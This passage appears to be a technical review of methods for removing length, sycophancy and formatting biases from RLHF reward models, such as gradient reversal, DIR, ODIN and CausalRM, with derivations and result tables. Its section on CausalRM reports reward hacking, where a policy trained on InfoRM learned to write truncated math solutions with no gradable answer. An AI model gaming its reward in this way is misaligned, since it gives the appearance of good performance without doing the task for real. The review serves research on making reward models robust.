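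A trained adversary does worse than the best possible one, so $H(A) - L_d$ is only a lower bound on the information. Training can push that bound to zero by fooling one particular adversary without removing the information. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest treating a high domain-classifier error, together with a low error on the main task, as a sign of success, but the domain-classifier error can also be high because the classifier is weak.

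They do not apply the full penalty from the start, because an untrained adversary produces noisy gradients. Instead $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. The results were good but uneven. When they moved from plain digits to digits blended into color photographs, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 81.5%, against 98.9% for a network that had learned from labeled images of the second kind. From plain digits to real house numbers, the method failed to improve on doing nothing. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) later turned the approach on attributes that a model should ignore for reasons of fairness. It proves guarantees under certain assumptions, and also discusses how hard it was to get the models to converge.

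### One update with numbers

Suppose the difference between the hidden states of two answers has two entries, the first reflecting content and the second length. For one pair the difference is $(0.5, 1)$, and the annotator preferred the first answer, which is also the longer one. The reward head has weights $(1, 0.5)$, so the scores differ by $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and the model assigns a probability of 0.731 to the annotator's choice. The adversary has weights $(0, 1)$. Its output is also 1, so it assigns a probability of 0.731 to the first answer being longer.

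For both losses, the slope with respect to that total is $-(1 - 0.731) = -0.269$. Multiplying by the weights gives the gradients on the hidden-state difference:

- preference loss: $-0.269 \times (1, 0.5) = (-0.269, -0.134)$
- adversary's loss: $-0.269 \times (0, 1) = (0, -0.269)$

With $\lambda = 1$, the reversal layer turns the adversary's gradient into $(0, +0.269)$, and the sum of the two gradients is $(-0.269, +0.134)$. For simplicity, suppose the learning rate is 1 and the update applies directly to the difference (a real network updates the weights that produce it). The difference then moves to $(0.769, 0.866)$. Without the adversary, it would have moved to $(0.769, 1.134)$.

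| λ | Change in content entry | Change in length entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.269 | +0.134 |
| 0.5 | +0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.269 | −0.134 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the two effects on length cancel. Below that, the model still learns to reward length, only more slowly, so a penalty that is too small does not remove the bias.

The adversary also learns in this step, and its weights go from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.134, 1.269)$. With the old weights, its confidence on the new hidden states would have dropped from 73% to 70%, but with the new weights it rises to 77%. The adversary now also uses the content entry to predict length, because the two go together in this pair. If they go together in most pairs, the next reversed gradient will push against content as well.

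### DIR: from a bias label to a loss

Li and colleagues presented their version of this idea for reward models at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They call it DIR, for Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward Models. Let $C$ be the reward model's prediction of which answer wins, $x$ the prompt, $y$ and $\bar{y}$ the two answers, and $b$ the unwanted attribute. The objective is

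$$\max\; I(C; x, y, \bar{y}) - \lambda\, I(C; b).$$

The first term has the same kind of lower bound as the preference term in InfoRM, and maximizing that bound again means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss. In the second term, InfoRM penalizes information about the whole input, while DIR penalizes only information about $b$.

Li and colleagues do not attack the second term directly. They start from a chain,

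$$b \to (x, y, \bar{y}) \to H \to C,$$

where $H$ holds the last hidden states of both answers. The texts determine $b$, the model computes $H$ from the texts, and it computes $C$ from $H$. The data processing inequality then gives $I(C;b) \le I(H;b)$, so removing $b$ from the hidden states removes it from the prediction.

Next they need a number to put on $I(H;b)$. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, had noticed that most existing estimators of mutual information were lower bounds, which are the wrong kind for a quantity that one wants to push down. Their own estimator is an upper bound:

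$$I_{\text{CLUB}}(H;b) = \mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}[\log p(b \mid H)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(H)p(b)}[\log p(b \mid H)].$$

The first average measures how likely each pair's attribute is given that pair's own hidden states. The second does the same after shuffling the attributes among the pairs. If hidden states and attributes are unrelated, shuffling changes nothing and the difference is zero. The proof that it never falls below the true value takes one step. The excess over $I(H;b)$ is the average over $b$ of

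$$\log p(b) - \mathbb{E}_{p(H)}[\log p(b \mid H)],$$

and since $p(b)$ is itself the average of $p(b \mid H)$, Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) makes this at least zero.

The CLUB bound can be loose. If the hidden states reveal which answer is longer with 90% reliability, and each answer is longer half the time, the true mutual information is 0.37 nats and the bound is 0.88. This matters little for minimization, because both reach zero together.

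Nobody knows $p(b \mid H)$, so Li and colleagues train an estimator $q(b \mid H)$, a two-layer classifier, to stand in for it. For a batch of $B$ pairs the reward model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_i \sum_j \log q(b_j \mid H_i)\right].$$

In their paper, the bracket has the opposite sign, which would make training add information about $b$. The sign here is the one their stated aim requires. For each batch, training encodes the answers, updates the estimator for some steps to improve its guesses, then freezes it and takes a step on the reward model. The estimator's learning rate is 0.001 and the reward model's initial rate is 0.000002, so the estimator can adapt quickly enough as the hidden states shift.

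For a yes-or-no attribute, the normalizing terms in the bracket cancel, leaving the covariance over the batch between $b$ and $f$, the estimator's log-odds that $b = 1$. DIR therefore penalizes the reward model to the extent that the estimator's log-odds track the true value of $b$. The gradient on each pair's log-odds is proportional to $b$ minus its batch average, so it does not shrink as the estimator becomes more confident. Under gradient reversal, the gradient is proportional to $b$ minus the adversary's predicted probability, so it is close to zero when the adversary is confident and correct, which is when there is most to remove. Ganin and Lempitsky knew of this problem and tried a pair of losses with stronger early gradients, but saw no significant improvement. The drawback of the covariance is that it can go far below zero. If the estimator is out of date, the reward model can lower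 its loss by encoding length with the opposite sign, which can be detected only with a freshly trained estimator.

Li and colleagues found it hard to predict an exact token count from a hidden state, so they define the attribute on the pair, as whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. The estimator takes the difference between the two hidden states as input. Giving it both states side by side instead was slightly worse on most measures and clearly worse on the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models (78.9% against 83.6%).

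### A weak estimator is a weak adversary

The proof of the upper bound uses the true $p(b \mid H)$. Cheng and colleagues state plainly that the guarantee goes once a learned $q$ replaces it. Rearranging the definitions shows by how much the estimate is off:

$$\hat{I} - I(H;b) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(H)p(b) \,\|\, q\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(H,b) \,\|\, q\big),$$

where $q$ on the right stands for the joint distribution $p(H)\,q(b \mid H)$. The estimate is an upper bound only while $q$ is at least as close to the real pairing of hidden states and attributes as to the shuffled one.

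In the earlier example, the hidden states reveal length with 90% reliability. If the estimator outputs 50% for every input, shuffling doesn't change its outputs, so the penalty is zero even though the true information is still 0.37 nats. The penalty then gives the reward model no training signal to remove that information. A weak adversary under gradient reversal fails in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the estimator is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in KL divergence, the estimate is either a valid upper bound or wrong by less than $\varepsilon$. They recommend a larger network to make $\varepsilon$ small. Li and colleagues mention that the estimator must be accurate, and their alternating updates help make it so, but their appendix states the inequality as if it held for any estimator. In practice, DIR's guarantee depends on how accurate its two-layer classifier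 is, and a new classifier trained afterwards may still find style information that the first one missed.

### Length

For the length experiments, Li and colleagues trained reward models built from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on a Skywork preference dataset of 80,000 pairs. The chosen texts are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Even so, the standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. With DIR, the correlation was 0.468.

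That is the lowest figure among the methods compared, but the drop is modest for a method that aims for zero information. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, because longer answers can be better. An estimator that learns only which answer is longer may also leave much of the other length information in place.

They then trained two policies with PPO, one starting from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and one from a Llama 3 model with only supervised fine-tuning. The comparison includes InfoRM, the off-the-shelf Skywork reward model and two methods aimed at length. PoE gives the reward model a second head that predicts length. ALBM, from *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), separates a length score from a quality score, then adds some of the length score back depending on the prompt. In each cell below, the first number is for the Llama3.1 policy and the second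 is for the other.

| Reward model | Average of nine benchmarks (%) | MT-Bench win rate against base model (%) | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 66.2 / 59.3 | 56.9 / 56.3 | 19.7 / 5.5 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 / 55.3 | 51.9 / 46.9 | 11.0 / 3.7 |
| ALBM | 63.9 / 57.7 | 50.6 / 53.8 | 10.6 / 5.1 |
| PoE | 63.1 / 57.9 | 51.3 / 48.8 | 11.4 / 3.3 |
| Skywork | 63.3 / 56.9 | 51.3 / 49.4 | 13.2 / 3.9 |

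DIR scores highest in every column, but the strength of the evidence varies. For the Llama3.1 policy, most of its lead over InfoRM comes from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, where DIR scores 55.9% and InfoRM 30.6%. Without TriviaQA, the average lead shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.7. For the other policy, the lead is spread over more tests and doesn't depend on a single benchmark. The MT-Bench percentages are all consistent with a sample of 160 comparisons, where chance alone moves a win rate by about four points either way, so a five-point difference between two methods is weak evidence. The length-controlled AlpacaEval result on Llama3.1 is the most impressive, and also the most relevant because the metric adjusts for verbosity.

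The trained policy also wrote shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens on a set of difficult chat prompts, against 754 for the baseline. It won 54.3% of the head-to-head comparisons, but the judge, a large Qwen model, was told to value concise answers, so part of that margin may be due to brevity. DIR added only 17 minutes to reward model training, which took 67 minutes with it, 50 without it and 75 with InfoRM.

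### Sycophancy and formatting

To create a sycophancy bias, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some pairs from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. In the harder version, the phrase went to the chosen answer 70% of the time. They then measured accuracy on natural pairs and on adversarial ones, where the rejected answer contains the phrase. The table gives the accuracy of the standard model, InfoRM and DIR, in that order.

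| Training pairs with the phrase | Natural pairs (%) | Adversarial pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 / 86.0 / 87.5 | 83.1 / 86.6 / 85.1 |
| 40% | 84.4 / 86.3 / 87.4 | 82.6 / 87.2 / 88.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 / 86.4 / 87.2 | 79.7 / 84.0 / 86.2 |

In the other six settings, the phrase is on the chosen answer 30% or 50% of the time. Across all nine settings, DIR is usually ahead, and it beats InfoRM on adversarial pairs in eight. InfoRM still does surprisingly well for a method that isn't told the phrase is a problem.

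Accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. A reward model that could not detect the phrase would score the same on natural and adversarial pairs, apart from chance differences. Averaged over the nine settings, the gap between the two is 3.5 points for the standard model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. When the phrase goes mostly to rejected answers in 40% of the pairs, DIR scores 87.4% on natural pairs and 93.9% on adversarial ones, which suggests that it has learned to penalize the phrase. So DIR gives the more accurate reward model here, but by this measure the model still responds to the phrase.

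The results were clearer for formatting. Li and colleagues used the same method as in the earlier injection experiment, with 0.7% biased pairs for bold text and 1.4% for lists. The standard model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% is neutral. A simpler method that penalizes only the linear correlation between score and format did about as well, at 50.5% and 53.0%, so catching nonlinear dependence helped little for this bias. DIR scored higher on three of four RewardBench categories, for example 80.1% against 72.8%, but lower on the fourth, 93.0% against 97.2%.

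Each named feature needs its own estimator, and the estimators can interfere with each other. With the phrase in 40% of the pairs, adding a sycophancy estimator alone raised adversarial accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%, but a model with estimators for both length and sycophancy reached only 84.4%. Its scores also correlated slightly more with length than those of the length-only model (0.445 against 0.424), though it had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off, which is fair for two features, but it is less clear what happens with ten.

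### Adversaries against scores and domains

*GUARD*, a workshop paper, uses an adversary to minimize the mutual information between the reward *score* and expert-defined categories of harm, so the hidden state may keep the category as long as the score does not reflect it. During PPO it also adds a curiosity bonus to keep the policy's answers diverse. The resulting reward model is close to neutral on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests for social stereotypes, and the method extends to the 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF. A companion position paper, *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models*, lists non-discrete attributes, the dynamics of reward hacking, and adversaries for larger models as open problems. The first matters for style because length is a number, and DIR handles it only by reducing it to "longer or shorter".

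DIAL, from Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses an adversary to carry preferences from one domain to another, for example from English to Korean. There are labeled pairs in the first domain and only unlabeled texts in the second. Instead of a classifier, the adversary is a *critic* that estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving one distribution onto the other:

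$$W_1(P, Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \mathbb{E}_{P}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f].$$

The critic serves as $f$. It is trained to score texts from the two domains as differently as possible, with a gradient penalty that roughly keeps its output from changing faster than its input. The language model then changes its embeddings to shrink the difference in scores. Wu and Choudhury chose this distance because it remains informative when the two domains do not overlap, a case where KL divergence can be undefined.

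With Gemma-2b, a small language model, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from formally rewritten Reddit posts to the messy originals. For transfer from short arguments to full student essays, the rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.508 to 0.556, but two simpler baselines reached 0.558 and 0.562.

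Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' texts. Training cannot change that distance, and the critic works on embeddings instead. The argument carries over to embeddings only if they keep whatever the true preferences depend on. It is reasonable to hope that they do when the critic hides language, because Korean answers as a class are no better or worse than English ones, so hiding the language need not hide anything about quality, but this is harder to assume for length.

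### What forced independence costs

In the Anthropic data, annotators prefer the longer answer in 58% of pairs. A reward model whose predicted winner carries no information about which answer is longer must pick the longer one half the time. It therefore disagrees with the annotators on at least 8% of pairs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 92%, however well it judges content. If annotators preferred the longer answer in 70% of pairs, the ceiling would be 80%. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves the general result. If two groups differ in how often the right answer is "yes", any representation that hides the group has a minimum joint error, which grows as the representation hides the group better.

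This ceiling applies to DIR's objective as Li and colleagues write it, but probably not to the one they use in training. They put the winner first in every pair, and the attribute records whether the *winner* was longer. To hide that attribute, the gap between winner and loser has to look the same whether the winner was the longer or the shorter answer. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly, by the same margin, would meet this requirement without losing accuracy.

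Real reward models are far from that. Without length information, they can no longer favor the longer answer when they cannot judge the content. They also lose information about any real quality, such as thoroughness, that shows up more strongly when the winner is long, because an adversary can use that quality to guess length.

Bu and colleagues measured the effect of suppressing length on a dataset of web-assisted answers. The methods they compared act on the training data or on the heads and their scores, with no adversary on the hidden state, but the trade-off is the same. A standard reward model agreed with annotators on 62.2% of pairs. Balancing the training data for length lowered this to 59.1%, and Odin, which routes length into a separate head, lowered it to 57.9%. The failure rate fell from 64% to between 37% and 39% on pairs where length had worked against the annotators' choice,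 but rose from 19% to about 45% where length had agreed with it. Bu and colleagues argue that some questions deserve long answers, and that treating length the same way everywhere discards a legitimate preference. Their own method, which lets the prompt decide how much length should count, reached 63.2%.

Li and colleagues respond that the loss of accuracy depends on $\lambda$, and that a moderate setting avoids it. They tried seven values from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1 the model behaved like a standard one. At 10 the correlation with length was lowest, but accuracy on RewardBench fell sharply, which they call over-correction. At 1 the correlation was much reduced and RewardBench accuracy was highest. They argue that a model without the shortcut has to learn more from the content.

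On RM-Bench, by contrast, the model with $\lambda = 10$ did best overall, with 70.2% against 69.4% for $\lambda = 1$. It gained 16.5 points on the hard pairs (47.9% to 64.4%) and lost 14 on the easy ones (88.9% to 74.9%), where, as Li and colleagues put it, simple heuristics often suffice. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on the test's mix of easy and hard pairs. The reply also rests on data in which the chosen answers were shorter on average. A reward model loses little without length information if length was a poor guide to the labels, and it may well lose more on data with the 58% tilt.

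A weaker constraint can reduce the amount of useful information lost. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) makes the reward independent of a sensitive attribute but lets it depend on other attributes that are allowed to matter. In its example, a tutoring chatbot's advice may vary with the user's age but not with their gender. The equivalent for style would let the reward depend on length only when the prompt calls for detail, which would require labeling the prompts as well as the answers.

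## Splitting the representation into a preference part and a style part

Training against an adversary removes style information from the hidden state, but usually removes some information about quality too. Other researchers keep the style information and try to confine it to a part of the representation that does not affect the score.

The idea resembles controlling for a variable in a regression. In the example with the 58% tilt, training gives longer answers a bonus of about 0.32. If a separate component supplies that bonus during training, the rest of the model only has to account for the choices that length doesn't explain. Developers can then drop that component before they train a policy, or use it selectively, as ALBM does.

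### ODIN: a quality head and a length head

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues attached two linear heads to the same hidden state $h$, one for quality and one for length:

$$r^Q = w_Q \cdot h, \qquad r^L = w_L \cdot h.$$

During training, the usual preference loss applies to the sum $r^Q + r^L$. Before policy training they discard the length head, and the policy learns from $r^Q$ alone. (The name refers to the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom.)

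The preference loss cannot produce this division by itself. The sum of two linear heads is one linear head with weights $w_Q + w_L$, so the loss is the same whichever head supplies the length bonus. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that a model cannot learn to separate the factors behind its data without supervision, unless the model and the data have some suitable structure built in. They therefore supervise every head except one. With $L$ for the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation over a training batch, they add

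$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L).$$

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head does not correlate with it. A second term, $|w_Q \cdot w_L|$, pushes the two weight vectors to be perpendicular. Normalizing the weights prevents $w_Q$ from being set to zero, which would satisfy both terms.

ODIN was trained from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

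Much of the length bias seems to have survived in ODIN. On pairs where annotators chose the longer answer, accuracy was 86.8% for the standard model and 82.4% for ODIN. On pairs where they chose the shorter one, it was 39.3% for the standard model and 45.4% for ODIN, which is still below chance. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the standard model scored the longer answer higher about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, still more often than the annotators chose it.

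A score with no correlation with length can still favor the longer answer in almost three pairs out of four, probably because the correlation is computed over a batch of answers to many different prompts, whereas a preference pair compares two answers to one prompt. For example, one prompt might have answers of 50 and 60 tokens, and another might have answers of 500 and 510. If the shorter answer to each prompt scores 0 and the longer one scores 1, the longer answer wins both comparisons, yet the correlation between score and length is 0.02. DIR avoids this problem by defining its attribute on the pair.

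Even so, the policies improved. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's judgments against average answer length. At average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained on a standard reward model, even though the standard policies had the benefit of reward clipping, a length penalty and a larger search over settings. Eight college students also compared answers from the two kinds of policy, using 60 prompts per comparison, and preferred ODIN's in every comparison. The policies compared had similar average lengths, so brevity can't explain the preference.

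Zhao and colleagues object that ODIN assumes a linear relation between length and reward. They instead train a small network to predict the score from length, then penalize any correlation between the score and that prediction. The sharp drop in rank correlation under ODIN partly answers this objection, because rank correlation also detects curved relations that only rise or only fall.

A correlation measured on held-out answers also cannot, on its own, show that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift of the bias onto another feature and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed evaluation set, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Telling them apart requires examining what the trained policy writes and measuring features other than the one under correction, such as confidence and sycophancy. ODIN's policy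 comparisons cover length and overall quality, so they would not reveal a shift toward flattery or heavier formatting.

### CausalRM: two latent codes and an adversary for preference

ODIN requires the style feature to be specified in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yupei Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces CausalRM, which is designed to avoid this requirement. It extends InfoRM from one latent code to two. The first, $z^c$, is meant to hold the "causal" factors that determine human preference, and the second, $z^{nc}$, everything else, including length and flattery.

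Both codes are Gaussian, and linear layers compute their means and variances from the hidden state. The first has 128 dimensions and the second 512. Three small linear modules use them:

- The reward head computes the score from $z^c$ alone. Once training is over, it uses the mean of $z^c$ in place of a random draw.
- The decoder reconstructs the hidden state from both codes together, and pays a squared-error loss for what it gets wrong.
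- The adversary predicts the annotators' choice from $z^{nc}$, through a gradient reversal layer.

With the published weights, the whole objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.001\,\mathrm{KL}_c + 0.001\,\mathrm{KL}_{nc} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The two KL terms are the same compression penalty as in InfoRM, one for each code. The adversary minimizes its own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, and the rest of the model minimizes the full expression.

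The auxiliary network in DIR predicts style, but this adversary predicts *preference* from the code that is supposed to hold style, and training removes from that code any information that helps the adversary. The reconstruction loss ensures that information unrelated to preference is still encoded.

### Accuracy and policies

Yang and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics, where the preferred answer is the correct one, and on the Anthropic dialogue data. They compared it with a standard reward model, InfoRM, and GoalRM, which adds a contrastive loss to help the model distinguish good answers from bad ones. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from test data of the same kind as the training data, and the second from other datasets. The last column gives the share of problems the trained policy solved.

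| Reward model | Accuracy on math pairs (%) | Accuracy on dialogue pairs (%) | Math policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before policy training) | – | – | 66.9 / 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.9 / 83.0 | 70.6 / 59.7 | 67.8 / 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 / 82.2 | 71.1 / 60.7 | 72.5 / 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 / 82.5 | 70.8 / 59.8 | 48.0 / 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 / 85.6 | 72.3 / 62.3 | 74.0 / 89.6 |

CausalRM scores highest in every column. Its leads in pair accuracy are between 1.2 and 2.6 points, and the averages vary by 0.5 points or less over three training runs, so the leads are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the largest lead comes from two of the five outside math datasets, and on the other three CausalRM is within a point of the standard model. The extra modules add little training time, with training on the math data taking 6.5 hours, against 6.2 for the standard model.

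Policy training with InfoRM left the math model much worse than it was before training. Yang and colleagues traced this to formatting: the policy increasingly wrote truncated solutions without the required boxed final answer, so there was no answer to grade. This is a clear case of reward hacking under a bottleneck, but it probably isn't a fair test of bottlenecks in general. The InfoRM baseline uses the recommended compression weight of 0.1, which Miao and colleagues had chosen on chat data. That is a hundred times the weight CausalRM uses, 0.001, and CausalRM's accuracy already deteriorates when the weight on the first code goes up to 0.01. The larger weight may have discarded too much mathematical information.

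A separate test is consistent with this. When Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in a solution from right to wrong, the score fell in 86% of cases for CausalRM, 65% for the standard model and only 29% for InfoRM. InfoRM's score still fell on average, so in many cases it may not have changed at all.

For dialogue, Alibaba's language model Qwen3-Max compared answers from the trained policies. On the Anthropic test sets, CausalRM's policy won 55% of comparisons with the standard model's policy and lost 12%. It won 46% and lost 17% against InfoRM's policy, and won 42% and lost 16% against GoalRM's. On other datasets the margins were smaller (51–16, 39–20 and 32–18, in the same order). CausalRM also won overall with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5 as judges.

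The size of these margins is uncertain. The reported win rates put CausalRM an average of 22 points ahead of InfoRM across the six datasets, but a bootstrap analysis of the same comparisons gives a 95% interval of 6 to 16 points. The two sets of figures for the standard model differ in the same way. CausalRM is ahead in both sets, but its lead may be about half what the main table implies.

### Length and a planted prefix

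To measure length sensitivity, Yang and colleagues grouped the correct answers in the math test sets by length and computed the average normalized score in each group. A good reward model should score the groups about equally, since all the answers are correct. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.14 for the single-code version and 0.12 for ODIN, which was given length as the bias to remove. The baselines mostly penalized long answers.

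The result is good, but it comes from mathematics data, where the label records whether the answer is correct and length is at most a side effect. The 58% tilt is in the Anthropic dialogue data, where the length test was not repeated.

The sycophancy test uses dialogue, and its data contains a phrase that predicts the labels. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. As a result, only one answer has the phrase in 68% of the pairs, and that answer is the chosen one in 94% of those pairs. They trained on this data and tested on pairs where 30% of both the chosen and the rejected answers had the phrase.

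| Reward model | Anthropic test pairs (%) | Change from clean training (points) | Other datasets (%) | Change from clean training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2 | −11.4 | 53.9 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2 | −8.9 | 56.9 | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 57.3 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 61.2 | −1.1 |

In this test, 42% of the pairs have the phrase in exactly one answer. A model that always preferred the answer with the phrase would be right on half of those pairs, and doing so would bring a model otherwise as accurate as CausalRM down to about 63%. The standard model's accuracy fell by roughly as much as one would expect if it had learned to follow the phrase, and CausalRM's fell very little.

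### Where should a feature that predicts the labels go?

The planted-phrase result is surprising because the training objective seems to favor the opposite outcome. In the Anthropic data, for example, length predicts the annotators' choices, so if it is in $z^{nc}$, the adversary can use it and the reversed gradient pushes it out. But if the hidden state contains length, the reconstruction loss still requires it to be in one of the codes, which leaves $z^c$, from which the model computes the score.

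The other terms do not prevent this. Knowing which answer is longer lowers the preference loss by up to 0.013 nats, but only if that information is in $z^c$. Moving it out of $z^{nc}$ lowers the total loss by another $0.05 \times 0.013 = 0.00065$ through the adversary's term. The compression penalty has the same weight for both codes, so it does not favor putting length in either one. It is also too small to keep length out of $z^c$. A dimension of $z^c$ that takes the value +1 for the longer answer and −1 for the shorter, with unit noise, adds only 0.001 nats per pair to the loss and would recover most of the 0.013.

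By this reasoning, the second code collects whatever does not predict the labels, and a standard reward model would give such features little weight anyway. The harmful style features are the ones annotators favor, and the objective puts those in the preference code. Yang and colleagues define a spurious factor as one that doesn't causally influence the true reward, but the adversary can only detect whether a factor predicts the label. A feature that predicts the label without being part of quality is therefore spurious by their definition, but the objective treats it as preference.

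The reconstruction argument is not conclusive, though. The objective trains the whole network, including the layers that produce the hidden state, so the model can also lower the reconstruction loss by simplifying the hidden state, and a feature could then disappear from both codes. The adversary is also linear, so $z^{nc}$ may still hold preference information that the adversary can't detect.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives accuracy on the math pairs and on the dialogue pairs with the planted phrase, for same-source and other data, with the standard model for comparison.

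| Version | Math pairs (%) | Dialogue pairs with planted phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1 / 85.6 | 70.6 / 61.2 |
| Single code | 66.1 / 82.5 | 66.8 / 57.3 |
| No reconstruction | 68.5 / 83.1 | 70.2 / 58.6 |
| No adversary | 67.0 / 81.5 | 67.3 / 57.2 |
| No compression of $z^c$ | 67.3 / 81.1 | 70.1 / 57.1 |
| No compression of $z^{nc}$ | 64.0 / 81.6 | 63.9 / 59.0 |
| No compression | 60.4 / 74.6 | 46.0 / 48.0 |
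| Standard reward model | 67.9 / 83.0 | 59.2 / 53.9 |

Removing the adversary lowers accuracy on both tasks and raises the length deviation on math from 0.03 to 0.13. But we can't tell from the ablations where length or the planted phrase ends up, because they all measure the final score. If the reconstruction loss moved the phrase into $z^{nc}$, removing that loss should hurt performance on the planted-phrase test, but it lowered performance by only 0.4 points on the Anthropic pairs.

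The single-code row also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Its accuracies are identical to those of the InfoRM baseline, so it appears to be the same model, with a compression weight of 0.1. If so, the comparison changes both the number of codes and the strength of compression. On math, removing any one component lowers accuracy on outside datasets to the level of the standard model or below.

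The objection above would be easy to test directly. One could train a probe to predict length from $z^c$ and another to predict it from $z^{nc}$ on the dialogue data, then do the same for the planted phrase. If the phrase were missing from $z^c$, the objection would be wrong about how the method behaves in practice, and that result would need an explanation.

### When can a model separate the two parts?

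The problem with CausalRM is a general one. Many different ways of splitting a representation fit the same data equally well, so training can't determine which split is correct. A hidden variable is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to some harmless relabeling. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which the non-spurious part of a text is identifiable.

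The method assumes that hidden variables $Z$ generate a prompt and answer $T$ through an invertible function $g$, so $T = g(Z)$. An observed label $S$, called a *surrogate*, records the unwanted attribute, such as the answer's length or the presence of a certain concept. The hidden variables split into $Z_S$, which depends on $S$, and $Z_C$, which is independent of $S$. The aim is to learn a code $\hat{Z}_C$ that is an invertible function of $Z_C$, and so contains everything in $Z_C$ and nothing else.

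Their first theorem says that this is possible if the distribution of $Z_S$ changes enough with $S$. In precise terms, take any set $A$ of hidden values, of nonzero size, for which membership depends on $Z_S$. There must be two values of the surrogate with

$$P(Z \in A \mid S = s_1) \neq P(Z \in A \mid S = s_2).$$

The proof is by contradiction. The learned code $\hat{Z}_C$ is independent of $S$, so any set of its values has the same probability whatever $S$ is. If $\hat{Z}_C$ depended on $Z_S$, some set of its values would correspond to a set $A$ of the kind just described, and the probability of $A$ would change with $S$. So $\hat{Z}_C$ cannot depend on $Z_S$. The learned codes together are an invertible function of $Z$, so $\hat{Z}_C$ is an invertible function of $Z_C$.

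Yang and colleagues prove a very similar theorem for CausalRM, with different "environments" in place of $S$. One of its assumptions is that the learned code already has the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM's objective doesn't enforce this, because the method uses no environment labels and no term that compares environments. The theorem therefore assumes the hardest part of what training should achieve. Ng and colleagues also need the corresponding independence, but they build it into the model and penalize violations.

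### How plausible are the conditions for text?

The condition on $S$ is more demanding than it looks. Ng and colleagues point out that their theorem needs only two values of the surrogate, where earlier work needed many. Let $Z_S$ be an answer's length on a standardized scale, and let $S$ record only whether the answer belongs to a shorter or a longer group. Suppose length follows a Gaussian with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The distance $|Z_S - 0.5|$ then has exactly the same distribution in both groups. A model could learn

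$$\hat{Z}_C = Z_C + |Z_S - 0.5|,$$

which is independent of $S$ and still carries information about length, namely how far the answer is from the midpoint. The theorem's condition fails here, because a length between 0 and 1 has a probability of 34% in either group. A finer surrogate, such as the token count, would close this particular gap.

The other assumptions fit text only loosely. A text is a string of discrete symbols, and a function from continuous hidden variables to discrete strings cannot be invertible, so $T = g(Z)$ can hold only approximately. The assumption that $Z_C$ and $S$ are independent is a bigger concern. If thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness depends on length and belongs to $Z_S$ by definition. The theorem then guarantees a code that lacks thoroughness as well as length. An adversary against length also removes thoroughness, but here the other code still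 contains it.

### CARD: the version with a style label

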